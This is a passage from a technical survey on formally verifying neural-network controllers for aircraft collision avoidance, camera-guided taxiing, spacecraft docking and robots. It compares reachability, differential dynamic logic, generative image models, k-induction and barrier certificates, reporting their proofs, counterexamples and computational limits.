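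Clavière and colleagues criticize an earlier reachability method for checking positions only at discrete times. Julian and Kochenderfer's computation has the same limitation, but it does not invalidate the HorizontalCAS result. The two aircraft approach each other at no more than 385 feet per second, so if they are at least 1,046 feet apart at every check, they cannot come closer than about 850 feet between checks.

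Clavière and colleagues tracked the motion continuously, enclosing each second of flight in ten successive boxes. They analysed the proposed ACAS Xu networks themselves, for two aircraft at the same altitude. The intruder appears 8,000 feet away and flies in a straight line at 600 feet per second, while the aircraft with the networks flies at 700. They divided the possible starting states into 198,764 pieces and split the difficult ones further. After 12 days on a 24-core computer, they had proved 90.3 percent of the starting states safe. For the rest, they had neither proved safety nor found a collision. The proofs covered only about 75 percent of the starting states in the hardest encounters, where the intruder approached from ahead on the left or right.

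### Searching backwards from collisions

A forward analysis has to follow every encounter, including the vast majority that end harmlessly. Bak and Tran started from the collisions instead. Since only relative positions matter, they placed the intruder at the origin, flying east, and divided all collision states into 1,267,200 pieces. The pieces differ in position, speeds, heading, previous advisory, and whether the aircraft are closing vertically. For each piece, the search goes through four steps:

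1. Compute exactly where the aircraft were one second earlier under the advisory then in force. For a fixed rate of turn, this is a linear calculation that works in both directions.
2. Round these earlier states to a grid and run the network at each grid point. Keep only the states from which it issues that advisory.
3. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter leads to this collision. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the system's range, the search has found a complete path from the start of an encounter to a collision.
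4. Replay the encounter with the original networks, without rounding. If the aircraft now miss each other, refine the grid and search again.

The search only has to run the networks, so their size and design hardly matter. But the number of grid points grows quickly with the number of inputs. Any proof also applies only to a controller that rounds its inputs in the same way, so engineers have to install the rounding step on board for the proof to cover the real aircraft.

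The coarsest grid, with steps of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, was enough to find real collisions within a minute. In one of them, the aircraft with the networks flies at 140 feet per second (83 knots), and the intruder approaches from the left at 1,113 feet per second (660 knots). The network issues a right-turn advisory as soon as the intruder comes within range, and the aircraft keeps turning right. It ends up flying in almost the same direction as the intruder, which passes 309 feet away, 56 seconds after the first advisory.

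Bak and Tran suggest that an earlier alert might prevent this collision, but the direction of the turn seems to matter at least as much. Under the same flight model, a steady weak left turn would have kept the aircraft about 2,700 feet apart, so a safe advisory was available and the network issued a different one.

An intruder flying near the speed of sound is unusual but within the range the networks were designed for. Another collision involves more ordinary speeds of 66 and 231 knots. Less than 20 seconds before the collision, the intruder's bearing passes through the point directly behind the aircraft, and the angle given to the network jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. The advisory switches from a weak left turn to a strong right turn at the same moment, and Bak and Tran consider the jump the likely cause of the collision. This jump would not occur in the input to a network that receives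 the intruder's position as two coordinates, as in the version of HorizontalCAS that Julian and Kochenderfer verified.

The search also produced a proof that the controller with rounded inputs has no collisions at any check when the aircraft's own speed is between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes on a server with 128 virtual processors. The checks are one second apart, but two aircraft meeting head-on at 1,200 feet per second each would cross the 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in less than half a second. The proof would have to be extended to continuous time to rule out collisions between checks. This gap does not affect the counterexamples, because each one includes a collision at a check.

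### One method for cars and aircraft

*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* offers the most direct test of whether a method for cars transfers to aircraft, because it applies the same method, VerSAILLE, to both cruise control and collision avoidance. Differential dynamic logic describes a machine as a short program that can contain commands, free choices and differential equations. A safety statement in this logic has the form

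start → [(controller; plant)*] safe

The asterisk allows any number of rounds of controller and plant, and the square brackets mean "after every possible run". In words, if the start condition holds, the machine is safe after any number of rounds.

Nobody could prove such a statement directly for a network with hundreds of neurons, so VerSAILLE proceeds in stages:

1. Engineers prove the statement for a *control envelope*, a rule that specifies all the permitted commands in each state without choosing among them. The braking rule in the highway study is an example. The proof also supplies an invariant set.
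2. A technique called ModelPlex converts the envelope into a formula that is true when a command is permitted in a given state.
3. A neural network verifier searches the invariant set for a state in which the network's command makes the formula false.
4. If no such state exists, the network only ever issues permitted commands, so the proof for the envelope also covers the network, for unlimited time.

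The third stage replaces the containment check and, like it, examines a single decision by the network. The proof about the envelope also covers the motion between decisions, so it rules out collisions during that time too.

As in the highway study, the formula usually contains squared speeds, and it can also have many nested conditions. A second technique, Mosaic, divides the inputs into non-overlapping pieces and encloses each curve between straight segments. This breaks the formula into queries that existing verifiers can search for violations. Some of the violations they find are artefacts of the straight segments. The network is a single linear function within a small region around each violation, so an exact solver can test the original formula there and discard false alarms. For one aircraft network, Mosaic needed about 19,000 queries, whereas expanding the formula in the obvious way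 could have produced up to 39 trillion cases.

The aircraft networks in this study issue nine vertical advisories, such as "do not climb" or "descend at 1,500 feet per minute or more", and a different network takes over after each advisory. These are not the ACAS Xu networks. Jeannin and colleagues had proved an envelope for this task in earlier work on ACAS X. The table compares the cruise-control network with the eight aircraft networks that the study checked.

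| | Cruise control | Vertical collision avoidance |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons per network | 256 | 270 |
| Queries per network | 20 | 1,700 to 21,800 |
| Time per network | 1.5 to 2 minutes | 17 minutes to 5.5 hours |
| Result | Falsified, then proved after retraining for all but the smallest gaps | Two networks proved, six falsified |

The cruise-control network initially chose unsafe commands for about 3 percent of its inputs. Two rounds of extra training on the counterexample regions removed all violations except some at very small gaps, where an emergency brake could take over. In this model, the front car never changes speed and the braking limit is 100 units for gaps of up to 100 units, so the result applies to a benchmark rather than a realistic car.

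Of the aircraft networks, only the two used after "do not climb" and "do not descend" advisories passed. Each of the others had thousands of regions with counterexamples. In one encounter, the network reverses an earlier instruction to climb and tells the aircraft to descend. Six seconds later, the aircraft is within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of the intruder. All these results assume an intruder in level flight and ignore "clear of conflict" advisories. When the intruder could climb or descend, a less thorough search found counterexamples even for the two networks that had passed.

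These failures are consistent with the proof for VerticalCAS because the two analyses examined different networks and different states. Julian and Kochenderfer followed encounters from their beginning, while VerSAILLE checks every state in the invariant set, whether or not a real encounter leads there. Engineers who find a counterexample therefore still have to establish whether the aircraft can reach that state.

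The reasoning behind VerSAILLE thus transferred from cars to aircraft unchanged, though the computation took hours instead of minutes. The reasoning depended on an envelope that someone had already proved safe, and the horizontal turns of ACAS Xu would need a separate envelope.

### What is harder in the air

An intruder aircraft can turn either way, climb, descend or speed up, whereas a lead car endangers the car behind it mainly by braking. A wider disturbance bound can partly account for this. The tables for HorizontalCAS allowed for an intruder that turns at up to 1 degree per second, but the proof for the original networks failed when the intruder could turn even slightly. Julian and Kochenderfer then reduced the penalty for alerts in the scores and trained new networks. These were provably safe when both aircraft's turn rates could vary by 0.2 degrees per second, but they alerted more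 often. Turning at 0.2 degrees per second for 80 seconds changes the intruder's course by 16 degrees, compared with 80 degrees at the maximum rate the tables allowed for.

Widening the bound further stops working once the intruder can match the aircraft's speed and manoeuvres, because it can then chase the aircraft into a collision and no controller can guarantee safety. Engineers therefore have to assume something about the intruder's behaviour, for example that it flies a predictable course or carries a compatible system.

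Even random wind can cause a controller that has passed its tests to fail. The VerSAILLE study also trained a network to steer an airship around obstacles in gusty wind. The network flew 30,000 time steps without a crash. Verification then took 4.1 hours and found potentially unsafe commands in large parts of the input space, including 72 regions with concrete counterexamples. The test flight had not encountered the dangerous sequences of gusts because they were so rare in random wind.

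Because each advisory depends on the last one, the previous advisory has to become part of the state. This adds little computation because it takes only five or nine values. A more serious difficulty is that the aircraft must choose from a short list of advisories. In the driving studies, the acceleration could take any value within a range, so each round of the backward recursion produced a single polytope. With five advisories, a round can produce five polytopes, and each of these can lead to five more in the next round. The method that computed the driving sets would therefore need to store them differently, for example as the cells that Julian and Kochenderfer used.

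Adding past advisories to the state can also model a pilot's delay in responding. For VerticalCAS, Julian and Kochenderfer assumed that the pilot might be following any of the last three advisories, and recorded those advisories for every reachable cell, which made the computation larger. They then found many possible collisions. A pilot who was slow to follow an advisory to descend could still be climbing and pass above the intruder. The network would then reverse its advisory, and this could happen repeatedly. Adding a rule to the controller that blocked a second reversal made the system provably safe again.

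Sensor error was harder to handle. When the position could be wrong by up to 5 percent of the distance, analysing HorizontalCAS took about a hundred times as long, and the proof failed. In many cells, the network could output either a strong left or a strong right turn, so the analysis could not rule out endless reversals. Julian and Kochenderfer suggest penalizing reversals more heavily or blocking repeated ones, as with pilot delay.

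None of these systems uses a full three-dimensional model. One system handles turns and receives the time until vertical separation is lost, while another handles climbs and receives the time until horizontal separation is lost. The driving studies divided speed and steering in a similar way, but they proved that each controller respects the limits the other relies on. The aircraft proofs assume that the times are correct, even though they can change suddenly if the intruder turns or changes its rate of climb.

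One remedy would be to set a contract that limits how quickly the countdown can change, and prove that both aircraft satisfy it. The alternative is a single model with about eight state variables for the relative position and the two velocities. With 40 divisions per variable, this model would have 6.6 trillion cells, almost 90,000 times as many as HorizontalCAS.

A second intruder aircraft adds its own position, heading and speed to the state. Even with fixed speeds, pairing every HorizontalCAS cell with every other would give more than 5 × 10¹⁵ combinations, so enlarging the state is impractical. ACAS X instead scores the advisories for each intruder and combines the scores. The rule that combines them is part of the controller, but none of these proofs covers it.

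As a first step towards a different method, Julian and Kochenderfer calculated how long an aircraft can safely ignore one intruder while it deals with another. HorizontalCAS remained provably safe when it did not respond until the intruder reached a circle extending 11,600 feet ahead of the aircraft and 2,000 feet behind. The proof failed when the circle extended only 10,000 feet ahead. If encounters with different intruders are far enough apart in time, engineers might therefore verify them one at a time.

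A safety proof for a car can rely on braking, because a stationary car needs no further decisions. An aeroplane has to keep flying, so a proof about it must either continue until the set of reachable states stops changing or end when the aircraft have separated. The set stopped changing 29 seconds after the loss of horizontal separation for VerticalCAS, and 115 seconds after the loss of vertical separation for HorizontalCAS. Clavière and colleagues instead end each encounter once the intruder is more than 8,000 feet away. This needs no new method and little extra computation, but it works only if the aircraft separate. In their model they eventually do, because the two speeds differ and the intruder flies straight. An intruder that matched the other aircraft's speed and course could stay nearby indefinitely.

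## Camera-guided aircraft and spacecraft docking

A collision-avoidance network receives distances, bearings and speeds, but a network that steers an aircraft by camera receives pixels, and nobody can write an equation that gives the pixels for each position of the aircraft. Spacecraft docking is easier in this respect, because engineers know the equations of motion well and the main study assumes that the controller receives the spacecraft's exact position and speed.

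### What the camera changes

The usual test case is an aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 m/s. Its state is the distance p from the centreline, in metres, and the heading error θ, in degrees. A network reads an image from a camera on the wing and outputs estimates p̂ and θ̂. A simple formula then sets the steering angle, also in degrees:

φ = −0.74p̂ − 0.44θ̂

With exact values of p and θ, this would be an ordinary containment check on two states. With the camera, the command is π(c(x, w)), where c(x, w) is the image that the camera takes in state x. The variable w stands for everything else that affects the image, such as light, weather and skid marks. The check becomes

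f(x, π(c(x, w))) ∈ S for every x in S and every w

and nobody has a formula for c. Engineers can't get round this by describing the images directly either. Even after the taxiing studies shrink each image to 8 × 16 grey pixels, the network has 128 inputs, and "all images that look like a runway" is not a box or a polytope.

Geometry can help in simple scenes, since the camera's position determines where the runway's edges appear. *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026) lists a model of image formation among the methods researchers have tried for runway landing. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) object in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* that geometric camera models do not extend to complex scenes.

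### Small changes around known inputs

A network is *locally robust* at a given photograph if it gives the same answer for every image that differs from the photograph by at most ε in each pixel. In *Formal Analysis of Neural Network-based Systems in the Aircraft Domain*, Kouvaros, Kyono and colleagues used a verifier called Venus to check this property for two networks developed by Boeing.

One network, with about 100,000 neurons, classifies obstacles in colour images of 255 × 255 pixels. Venus had up to two hours to check the network's robustness on each of 20 images, all of which the network had classified correctly. At ε = 0.0001, Venus proved robustness for all 20, taking about 42 minutes per image. At 0.001, it proved robustness for six, disproved it for two and ran out of time on the other 12. At 0.01, it proved robustness for none and disproved it for ten. These proofs do not show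 that the network classifies images correctly, and its overall error rate was about 30 percent.

Boeing's other network helps an aircraft land at an airport without a control tower. It takes eight inputs, which give the position, heading and speed of the aircraft and of one other vehicle, and outputs the probability that the two will collide. If the probability exceeds a threshold, set at 0.75 in the study, the aircraft abandons the landing and goes around. The network does not steer the aircraft or process images, although it is sometimes described as a landing controller.

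This network has only two hidden layers of 128 neurons, and Venus finished every query in under a second. Kouvaros and colleagues tested 50 situations that ended safely and 50 that ended in a collision, all of which the network had classified correctly. When every input could change by up to 1.5, the network's classification stayed the same in all the safe situations and in 45 of the collision situations. Some of the five failures may not be mistakes, because a change in the other vehicle's speed can turn a collision into a safe pass.

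The results cover 100 small boxes in an eight-dimensional space. They are also open-loop, so they do not show that the warning comes early enough to prevent a collision. A closed-loop proof would need a model of the go-around and a set of states from which the maneuver always succeeds.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

In *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021) replaced the taxiing aircraft's camera with a neural network that generates images. They trained this network, the generator, to fool a second network that was learning to tell generated images from real ones. The pair is called a *generative adversarial network*, or GAN. The generator's inputs were p, θ and two *latent variables*, numbers without a fixed meaning that account for differences between images taken in the same state.

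The training set contained 10,000 images from a flight simulator, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. A large convolutional generator learned from these images, and a smaller one with four hidden layers of 256 neurons then learned to imitate it. Joining this smaller generator to the controller gave a single network with four inputs instead of 128. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes this joined network in a benchmark.

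The analysis could then follow the cell-by-cell method that Julian and Kochenderfer had used for collision avoidance. Katz and colleagues used 16,384 cells and started with all positions on the runway and heading errors of up to 10 degrees. After 16 seconds of simulated time, the set of reachable cells had shrunk to an invariant set near the centreline.

A separate analysis proved that the aircraft stays on the runway for a large range of starting states. The analysis was inconclusive when the aircraft started near an edge, pointing outwards, probably because the aircraft has no time to turn back.

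These results hold for every image the generator can produce, but the real camera may produce others. Katz and colleagues therefore used a verifier to find the closest generated image to each training image. For the generator they chose, the worst match showed the runway's edge line at a slightly wrong angle. The test also showed that an alternative generator had failed to learn the dashes of the centreline. Because the test compares generated images only with training images, it cannot detect conditions missing from the training data, such as rain or dusk.

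A proof about generated images may also fail for real images that closely match them, because a small change in the pixels can alter the network's estimate. To extend the proof to real images, engineers would have to show that every real image lies within some distance r of a generated one for the same state, and then verify the controller on all generated images with added noise of up to r. Katz and colleagues left verification with added noise to future work.

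They also narrowed the range of the latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, because the generator produced faulty images near the ends of the original range. Their test showed little loss of coverage. An assessor should still know about the narrower range, since it determines which images the proof covers.

### Analysing several steps together

Katz and colleagues' method computes the range of steering angles for a cell, then treats the angle as independent of the state within that cell. This makes the computed sets too large, as in the earlier two-neuron example. Rounding each set outwards to whole cells enlarges it again at every step.

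Cai and colleagues reduced both errors. *Composition* joins the aircraft's equations of motion to the generator and controller, so the analysis tracks which steering angle goes with which state. *Unrolling* then chains two or more copies of this loop and rounds to cells only at the end.

Their first attempt at composition used α,β-CROWN, which can handle the tangent in the steering equation. It failed because the early bounds on the angle were wide enough to include 90 degrees, where the tangent is infinite. They then switched to nnenum, an exact verifier for ReLU networks, and replaced the equations of motion with a linear approximation whose error they bounded.

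For the same taxiing problem, the final invariant set shrank from 661 cells with the old method to 383 with composition and 240 with two unrolled steps. Computation time rose from 51 hours for one step to 3,955 hours for two. The smaller set was unnecessary for the original problem, but when the cells were twice as wide and high, only the two-step analysis could prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway.

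The same study supplied the emergency-braking problem on which CLIPPER later settled some of the undecided cells. The problem shows how badly rounding can distort the analysis of a slow system. Each cell covers 0.6 metres, and the controller acts 20 times a second. A car travelling at 0.3 m/s moves 1.5 centimetres per step, which is enough to touch the next cell. The analysis marks that whole cell as reachable and repeats from its far side. In effect, it treats the car as moving 0.6 metres per step, or 12 m/s, and hitting an obstacle 60 metres away. Analysing one step at a time therefore proved none of the 10,000 cells safe, while unrolling three steps proved 2,669 safe.

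Slowing the controller down helped more than unrolling. The undecided share fell from 38.7 percent to 7.4 percent at 10 decisions a second, and to 3.5 percent at five. The slower controllers performed slightly worse, with simulation finding crashes in 1.7 and 4.4 percent more cells, respectively. An engineer might accept that tradeoff, but the proof would then cover only the slower controller.

### Better images and complete answers

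Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all 10,000 cells of the braking problem at the original 20 decisions a second. They proved 6,536 safe and found a crash in each of the other 3,464. For more than half of the proofs, they computed the reachable states up to an intermediate step, then worked backwards from a collision to show that none of those states could lead to one. The computation took 1,043 hours on graphics processors, almost all of it on the cells that Cai and colleagues had left open.

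This complete result applies to a generator whose images only loosely resemble the simulator's, scoring 0.449 on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. Akinwande and colleagues therefore propose a different kind of generator, a small network that learns directly from pairs of states and simulator images. Its latent variables are physical quantities such as lighting, so an operator can tell which conditions a proof covers.

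The new generator, with 30,000 parameters, scored 0.713 on the grey braking images. For taxiing, a version about the same size as the one Katz and colleagues used raised the score from 0.849 to 0.904. Akinwande and colleagues did not repeat the taxiing proof with this version, but they used a new generator for a colour version of the braking problem. There they replaced the original image-reading network with one that is easier to verify, and settled more than 80 percent of the cells.

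All the images in that work came from simulators, and no theorem relates the generator to a real camera. Landing is further from a complete proof than taxiing. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) had to shrink its runway images to 32 × 32 pixels to suit current verifiers, and its network only decides whether the image contains a runway. *LARD 2.0* (2026) notes that studies of camera-based landing rarely describe their operating domain in detail, which makes it hard to determine the range of images a generator would need to cover.

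### Treating the estimate as a bounded error

A different approach leaves images out of the proof. Suppose engineers know that the estimate x̂ always lies within some bound of the true state, so that x̂ = x + e with |e| ≤ ē for each component. The containment check then becomes

f(x, π(x + e), d) ∈ S for every x in S, every |e| ≤ ē and every allowed d

The error e adds only a few inputs to the verification problem, so the procedure from the driving studies needs little change. As with any disturbance, there may be no usable safe set if the error is too large.

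Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, combined this idea with the grid method for computing safe sets. Because the controller is fixed, the computation searches only for the worst error and disturbance. The result is the set of states from which the controller is safe.

For the taxiing aircraft, they used the steering formula above and added a third state, the distance travelled along the runway. The grid had about a million points, and each computation took under two seconds. They measured the image network's errors on test images from the simulator and set the error bounds to cover a chosen share of those errors. An aircraft starting on the centreline and pointing straight ahead was provably safe for 20 seconds with bounds covering up to 99.68 percent of the test errors.

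A short calculation shows how large those bounds must have been. If the position estimate is always wrong by e metres and the heading estimate by η degrees, the aircraft settles where the steering angle is zero, which is

e + 0.59η

metres from the centreline. The runway's edge is 10 metres away. This loop is well damped, so errors that vary over time can do little more harm than constant ones, and it takes a combined error of roughly 10 metres to push the aircraft off. The proof therefore failed at 99.7 percent because the image network was occasionally wrong by many metres. Changing the two steering gains produced controllers that were safe at that level too, but improving the estimates in the worst images might be worth more.

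Lin and colleagues also verified a learned controller for a rover that drives among obstacles in the dark. The error in its position estimate can grow by 0.1 metres in each direction for every second its headlights are off. At each grid point and time, α,β-CROWN bounded the commands the network could issue for any estimate within that error. The grid computation then assumed the worst command in that range. Computing the command bounds took about 30 minutes, and computing the safe set took another 20 seconds. The method also determined how long the rover can safely drive before it must turn on its headlights.

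Random testing did much worse on the same rover, missing many states from which the worst sequence of errors causes a collision. Lin and colleagues ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from every grid point, using the conventional controller that the network had learned to imitate. In a simpler test with one obstacle, the verification tool NNV was sound but more cautious, and the volume of states it marked as potentially unsafe was 1.9 to 3.2 times as large.

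### When the bound holds for most frames

A proof with bounded error assumes that the estimate never leaves its bounds. Test data support a weaker claim, that it stays within them on most frames. Suppose the share is 99.9 percent and the camera takes 10 frames a second. Five minutes of taxiing contain 3,000 frames, so the estimate can be expected to exceed its bounds

3,000 × 0.001 = 3 times

At the taxiing study's 99.68 percent, the expected number of errors above the bound in five minutes is about 10. Even at 99.9 percent, the chance of having none in that time would be only 5 percent if the errors were independent.

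A single bad frame may do no harm, because it affects the steering for only a tenth of a second. But camera errors tend to come in runs, because the same shadow or wet patch can spoil every frame for several seconds. The expected number of bad frames is the same whether they are scattered or consecutive. In both cases, the assumption behind the proof has failed, so the guarantee no longer applies to that trip.

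To have a 99.9 percent chance of staying within the bounds for five minutes, the estimate can exceed them on only about one frame in three million. Confirming that rate with 95 percent confidence would take about nine million independent test frames with no violations. At 10 frames a second, that is 250 hours of video, but neighbouring frames are so similar that much more would be needed. The test frames must also come from the conditions in which the aircraft will operate. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that, in practice, assurance for a neural network often consists only of an evaluation on data held back from training. Such an evaluation can estimate how often the bounds fail, and a run-time monitor may catch some of the failures, but neither establishes a worst-case bound.

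### Docking in orbit

In docking, a small spacecraft approaches a larger one that stays at the origin of the coordinates. For motion in the plane of the orbit, the standard equations are

ẍ = 2nẏ + 3n²x + Fₓ/m

ÿ = −2nẋ + F_y/m

where Fₓ and F_y are the thrusts, m is the mass and n is the angular speed of the orbit. The equations are linear approximations that suit short distances. Mandal, Newell and colleagues (2024), in *Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers*, use a mass of 12 kilograms and n = 0.001027 radians per second, or one orbit in about 102 minutes. At 25 metres and 0.2 m/s, the orbital terms add up to at most about half a millimetre per second squared. The equations also have an exact solution for constant thrust, so engineers can add the plant to the network as a linear layer without an approximation error from the time steps.

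Mandal and colleagues had to adjust the requirements more than the plant. The spacecraft's speed must not exceed 0.2 + 2nr metres per second at distance r, and the formulas for speed and distance both contain square roots. They replaced each formula with the maximum of 400 linear functions, one per direction, which is accurate to about 0.003 percent. They also replaced the circular docking area, half a metre in radius, with a square that fits inside it.

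A new controller was then designed to be easier to verify. It had two hidden layers of 20 neurons, compared with two of 256 in an existing controller. It used ReLU neurons instead of tanh, no longer took the current speed and the speed limit as inputs, and was trained from starting distances of up to 5 metres instead of 150. A new reward favoured flying directly towards the target. These changes matter because some of the old controller's trajectories first moved away from the target and turned back only after many steps.

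### Induction over several steps

Docking also requires the spacecraft to arrive, which the containment check does not show. Showing that it arrives requires a quantity that keeps falling. Distance to the target does not always keep falling, because a spacecraft that starts by drifting away cannot reverse immediately, so the distance grows at first.

Mandal and colleagues used *k-induction*, which examines k steps together instead of one. From any state within the chosen limits, they wanted to prove that after some number of steps k at least one of two quantities has fallen by a fixed amount:

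- the distance, measured as |x| + |y|
- the speed, measured as |ẋ| + |ẏ|

If the spacecraft never came closer, its speed would have to keep falling by that amount. Speed cannot fall below zero, so the spacecraft must eventually come closer.

Along each axis, the check covered positions up to 25 metres from the target and speeds up to 0.2 m/s. These states were divided into 71 regions, and the verifier Marabou proved the property in all of them. The required k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Most regions took a few seconds or less, but the slowest took over an hour, and the regions near the target were the hardest.

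The proof shows that the spacecraft starts to approach, but not that it docks. Mandal and colleagues did not prove that it keeps getting closer afterwards, which they left to future work. The proof also holds only if the spacecraft stays within the limits that the verifier checked, and this is not guaranteed for one that starts near the edge and is moving outwards. The proof does not show that the spacecraft obeys the speed limit.

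### A certificate for arrival and safety

A *neural Lyapunov barrier certificate* covers both requirements. It is a second network V that assigns a number to every state and satisfies four conditions, with α > β ≥ γ and ε > 0:

- V is at least γ everywhere.
- V is at most β in every starting state.
- V is at least α in every unsafe state.
- Wherever V is at most β and the spacecraft has not arrived, V falls by at least ε in the next step.

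A spacecraft that starts with V at most β cannot enter an unsafe state, because V would have to rise. It must also arrive within (β − γ)/ε steps, since V cannot fall below γ. The states with V ≤ β are therefore a safe set until the spacecraft arrives, and the fourth condition replaces the containment check.

The method trains the controller and the certificate together. Marabou then searches for states that violate a condition, and any it finds are used in the next round of training. Mandal and colleagues report that this approach gave guarantees of both safety and arrival for the docking problem, and they call these their most complete results. The guarantees apply to a controller trained for the purpose, so the method is less useful to an assessor who has to judge a finished network.

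### Why reachability gave no guarantee

The same team tried several reachability methods on the docking problem, but none produced a guarantee. Working forwards, they could not find the required sequence of sets ending entirely inside the docking area. Working backwards from that area, they had difficulty finding a large enough set of earlier states at each step.

They also divided the states into cells and drew an arrow from one cell to another whenever some state in the first could reach the second. If the arrows contain no loop and none leads out of the region, every path must end at the target. But the arrows contained loops, even after the team made the cells smaller. A loop does not mean that a real spacecraft can circle forever, because the arrow into a cell and the arrow out of it may involve different states. The certificate avoids this problem by assigning a value to each state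 instead of treating a whole cell as one state.

The team also tried using distance and angle as the states instead of x and y. This simplified the condition for approaching the target but made the linear equations of motion strongly nonlinear. The team could not verify the result and went back to x and y. No tool in the earlier closed-loop comparison solved its docking problem either.

None of these docking proofs allows for errors in the measured position and speed. A proof for a camera-guided spacecraft would need an error bound that holds in every frame and is small enough for a docking area 0.7 metres across.

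### A learned controller in orbit

The learned *LeLaR* attitude controller has already flown in orbit aboard the InnoCube satellite, though attitude control is a different task from docking. A successful manoeuvre is good evidence that the simulator matched the satellite in the states the satellite passed through. To cover the remaining angles and rates of rotation, engineers would need a proof over the whole operating domain and error bounds for the attitude sensors.

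## Industrial robots

A wheeled robot in a warehouse moves much like a slow car, so the verification methods from driving need little change. A robot arm has more state variables, and the positions it must avoid are harder to describe in terms of them. Most proofs about arms therefore show that the arm can always stop in time, whatever the learned controller commands, and involve no analysis of the controller itself.

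### Learned navigation on wheels

A common model of a wheeled robot has three states, its position (x, y) and its heading θ:

ẋ = v cos θ

ẏ = v sin θ

θ̇ = ω

The commands are the forward speed v and the turning rate ω. As in lane keeping, the speed multiplies a function of the heading, so the model is close to linear only near a fixed speed and heading. The robot is otherwise easier to handle than a car because it can turn on the spot and stop within a short distance.

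Such a robot often has no lane to follow and no map. Amir, Corsi and colleagues (2022), in *Verifying Learning-Based Robotic Navigation Systems*, studied this case with the Turtlebot 3, a small research robot. Its network takes as input the readings of seven laser distance sensors, spaced 30 degrees apart, and the direction and distance of the target. The network has two hidden layers of 16 neurons each and 483 adjustable parameters in all. At each step it moves the robot forward or turns it 30 degrees left or right.

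In one study, researchers trained networks with three common reinforcement-learning algorithms and kept 780 that had succeeded in at least 96 percent of their training runs. They then used the verifier Marabou to search for sensor readings that would make a network drive the robot forward into an obstacle even though another direction was free. Marabou found such readings for 752 of the 780 networks.

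| Training algorithm | Networks | Can drive into an obstacle | Can turn left and right forever |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDQN | 260 | 260 | 260 |
| Reinforce | 260 | 256 | 145 |
| PPO | 260 | 236 | 214 |

The last column concerns a robot that never reaches its target because it keeps turning on the spot. A proof of this has to cover more than one of the robot's steps, and nobody can calculate the next sensor readings without a map. Amir and colleagues avoided the problem by making the turning angle equal to the angle between neighbouring sensors. After a right turn, the readings l₁, …, l₇ become l₂, …, l₈, so only one of them is new. After a left turn and then a right turn, all seven return to their original values, so a deterministic network that makes these two turns will repeat them forever.

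The researchers also checked for robots that turn in full circles, which takes 12 steps. The one-step queries usually finished within seconds and the two-step queries within minutes, but the 12-step queries often ran for hours, and many reached the 12-hour limit. Only two networks passed every check, and they were not equally useful, because one needed twice as much free space ahead as the other before it would move forward.

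The collision check is close to a full containment check. Turning on the spot cannot cause a collision, so a robot that never moves forward into an obstacle stays safe indefinitely among stationary obstacles. But the queries cover only readings in which one direction is blocked and the others are clear. The proof does not cover a robot in a corner, a robot facing a table leg that falls between two laser beams, or a person walking past.

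The refutations are more convincing. Some counterexamples may require an arrangement of obstacles that is rare in practice, but experiments on a physical robot confirmed that networks that had failed verification did behave badly. A search that follows the network's gradients, which needs less computation than verification, found only 1,421 of the 2,126 collision violations. In 21 cases, DDQN networks that had satisfied one of the full-circle properties no longer did after further training, compared with one case for PPO.

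Later analyses of wheeled robots cover whole trajectories. Examples are the analyses of the unicycle in the comparison of closed-loop tools and of the rover that drives in the dark. Attala (2023), in *Verification of RoboChart Models with Neural Network Components*, instead aims to prove that when a neural network replaces an existing controller, the robot's software behaves as before, except that its outputs may differ by up to a constant ε. The method combines Marabou with Isabelle, a general theorem prover, and the case study is a Segway robot that balances on two wheels.

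This method suits a factory where engineers already trust the conventional controller. If they have shown that the robot tolerates an error of ε in every command, that result can carry over to the network. The method applies only to controllers that run in a fixed cycle and keep no memory between cycles. Attala left part of the automation to later work.

### What changes with an arm

An arm with n joints has 2n states, n angles and n speeds, so six or seven joints give 12 or 14. Its equations of motion have the form

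M(q) q̈ + C(q, q̇) q̇ + g(q) = τ

where q lists the joint angles and τ the torques of the motors. M describes how hard the arm is to accelerate, C q̇ covers the forces that one moving joint exerts on the others, and g is the pull of gravity. All three change with the arm's posture, and they also change when the arm picks something up.

The forbidden region is often simple in space and complicated in joint angles. Take a flat arm with two links, each half a metre long, and a wall 0.8 metres from its base. The tip stays clear of the wall if

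0.5 cos q₁ + 0.5 cos(q₁ + q₂) < 0.8

where q₁ is the angle of the first link and q₂ the bend at the elbow. When the first link points straight at the wall, the elbow must bend by more than 53 degrees, in either direction. With the first link turned by 30 degrees, the forbidden bends run from about −73 to 13 degrees. Beyond 53 degrees, the tip can't reach the wall and every bend is allowed.

The wall is a single linear inequality in Cartesian coordinates, but in joint angles it becomes a curved unsafe region surrounded by safe states. The arm is safe with its elbow bent 60 degrees to either side but unsafe when straight, halfway between the two, so no single polytope can contain all the safe states and exclude the unsafe ones. A real arm must also keep its elbow, forearm and tool clear of every obstacle, and each of these constraints adds another curved region.

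The method from driving fails here because it needs few state variables and a safe set with flat faces, and industrial arms have neither. The most complex arm in the studies of neural network verifiers had two joints and four state variables. *Learned Lyapunov Shielding for Adaptive Control* (2026) trained a controller with a Lyapunov-based shield for a larger arm, a simulated seven-joint Franka carrying loads of up to 5 kilograms, with 35 numbers describing the arm and the controller's internal state. However, training and running a controller at that size is much easier than checking every one of its states. The learned part brought no improvement because the conventional controller already had the simulator's exact equations. Tests on simulated arms can therefore miss the modelling errors that a learned controller is supposed to correct.

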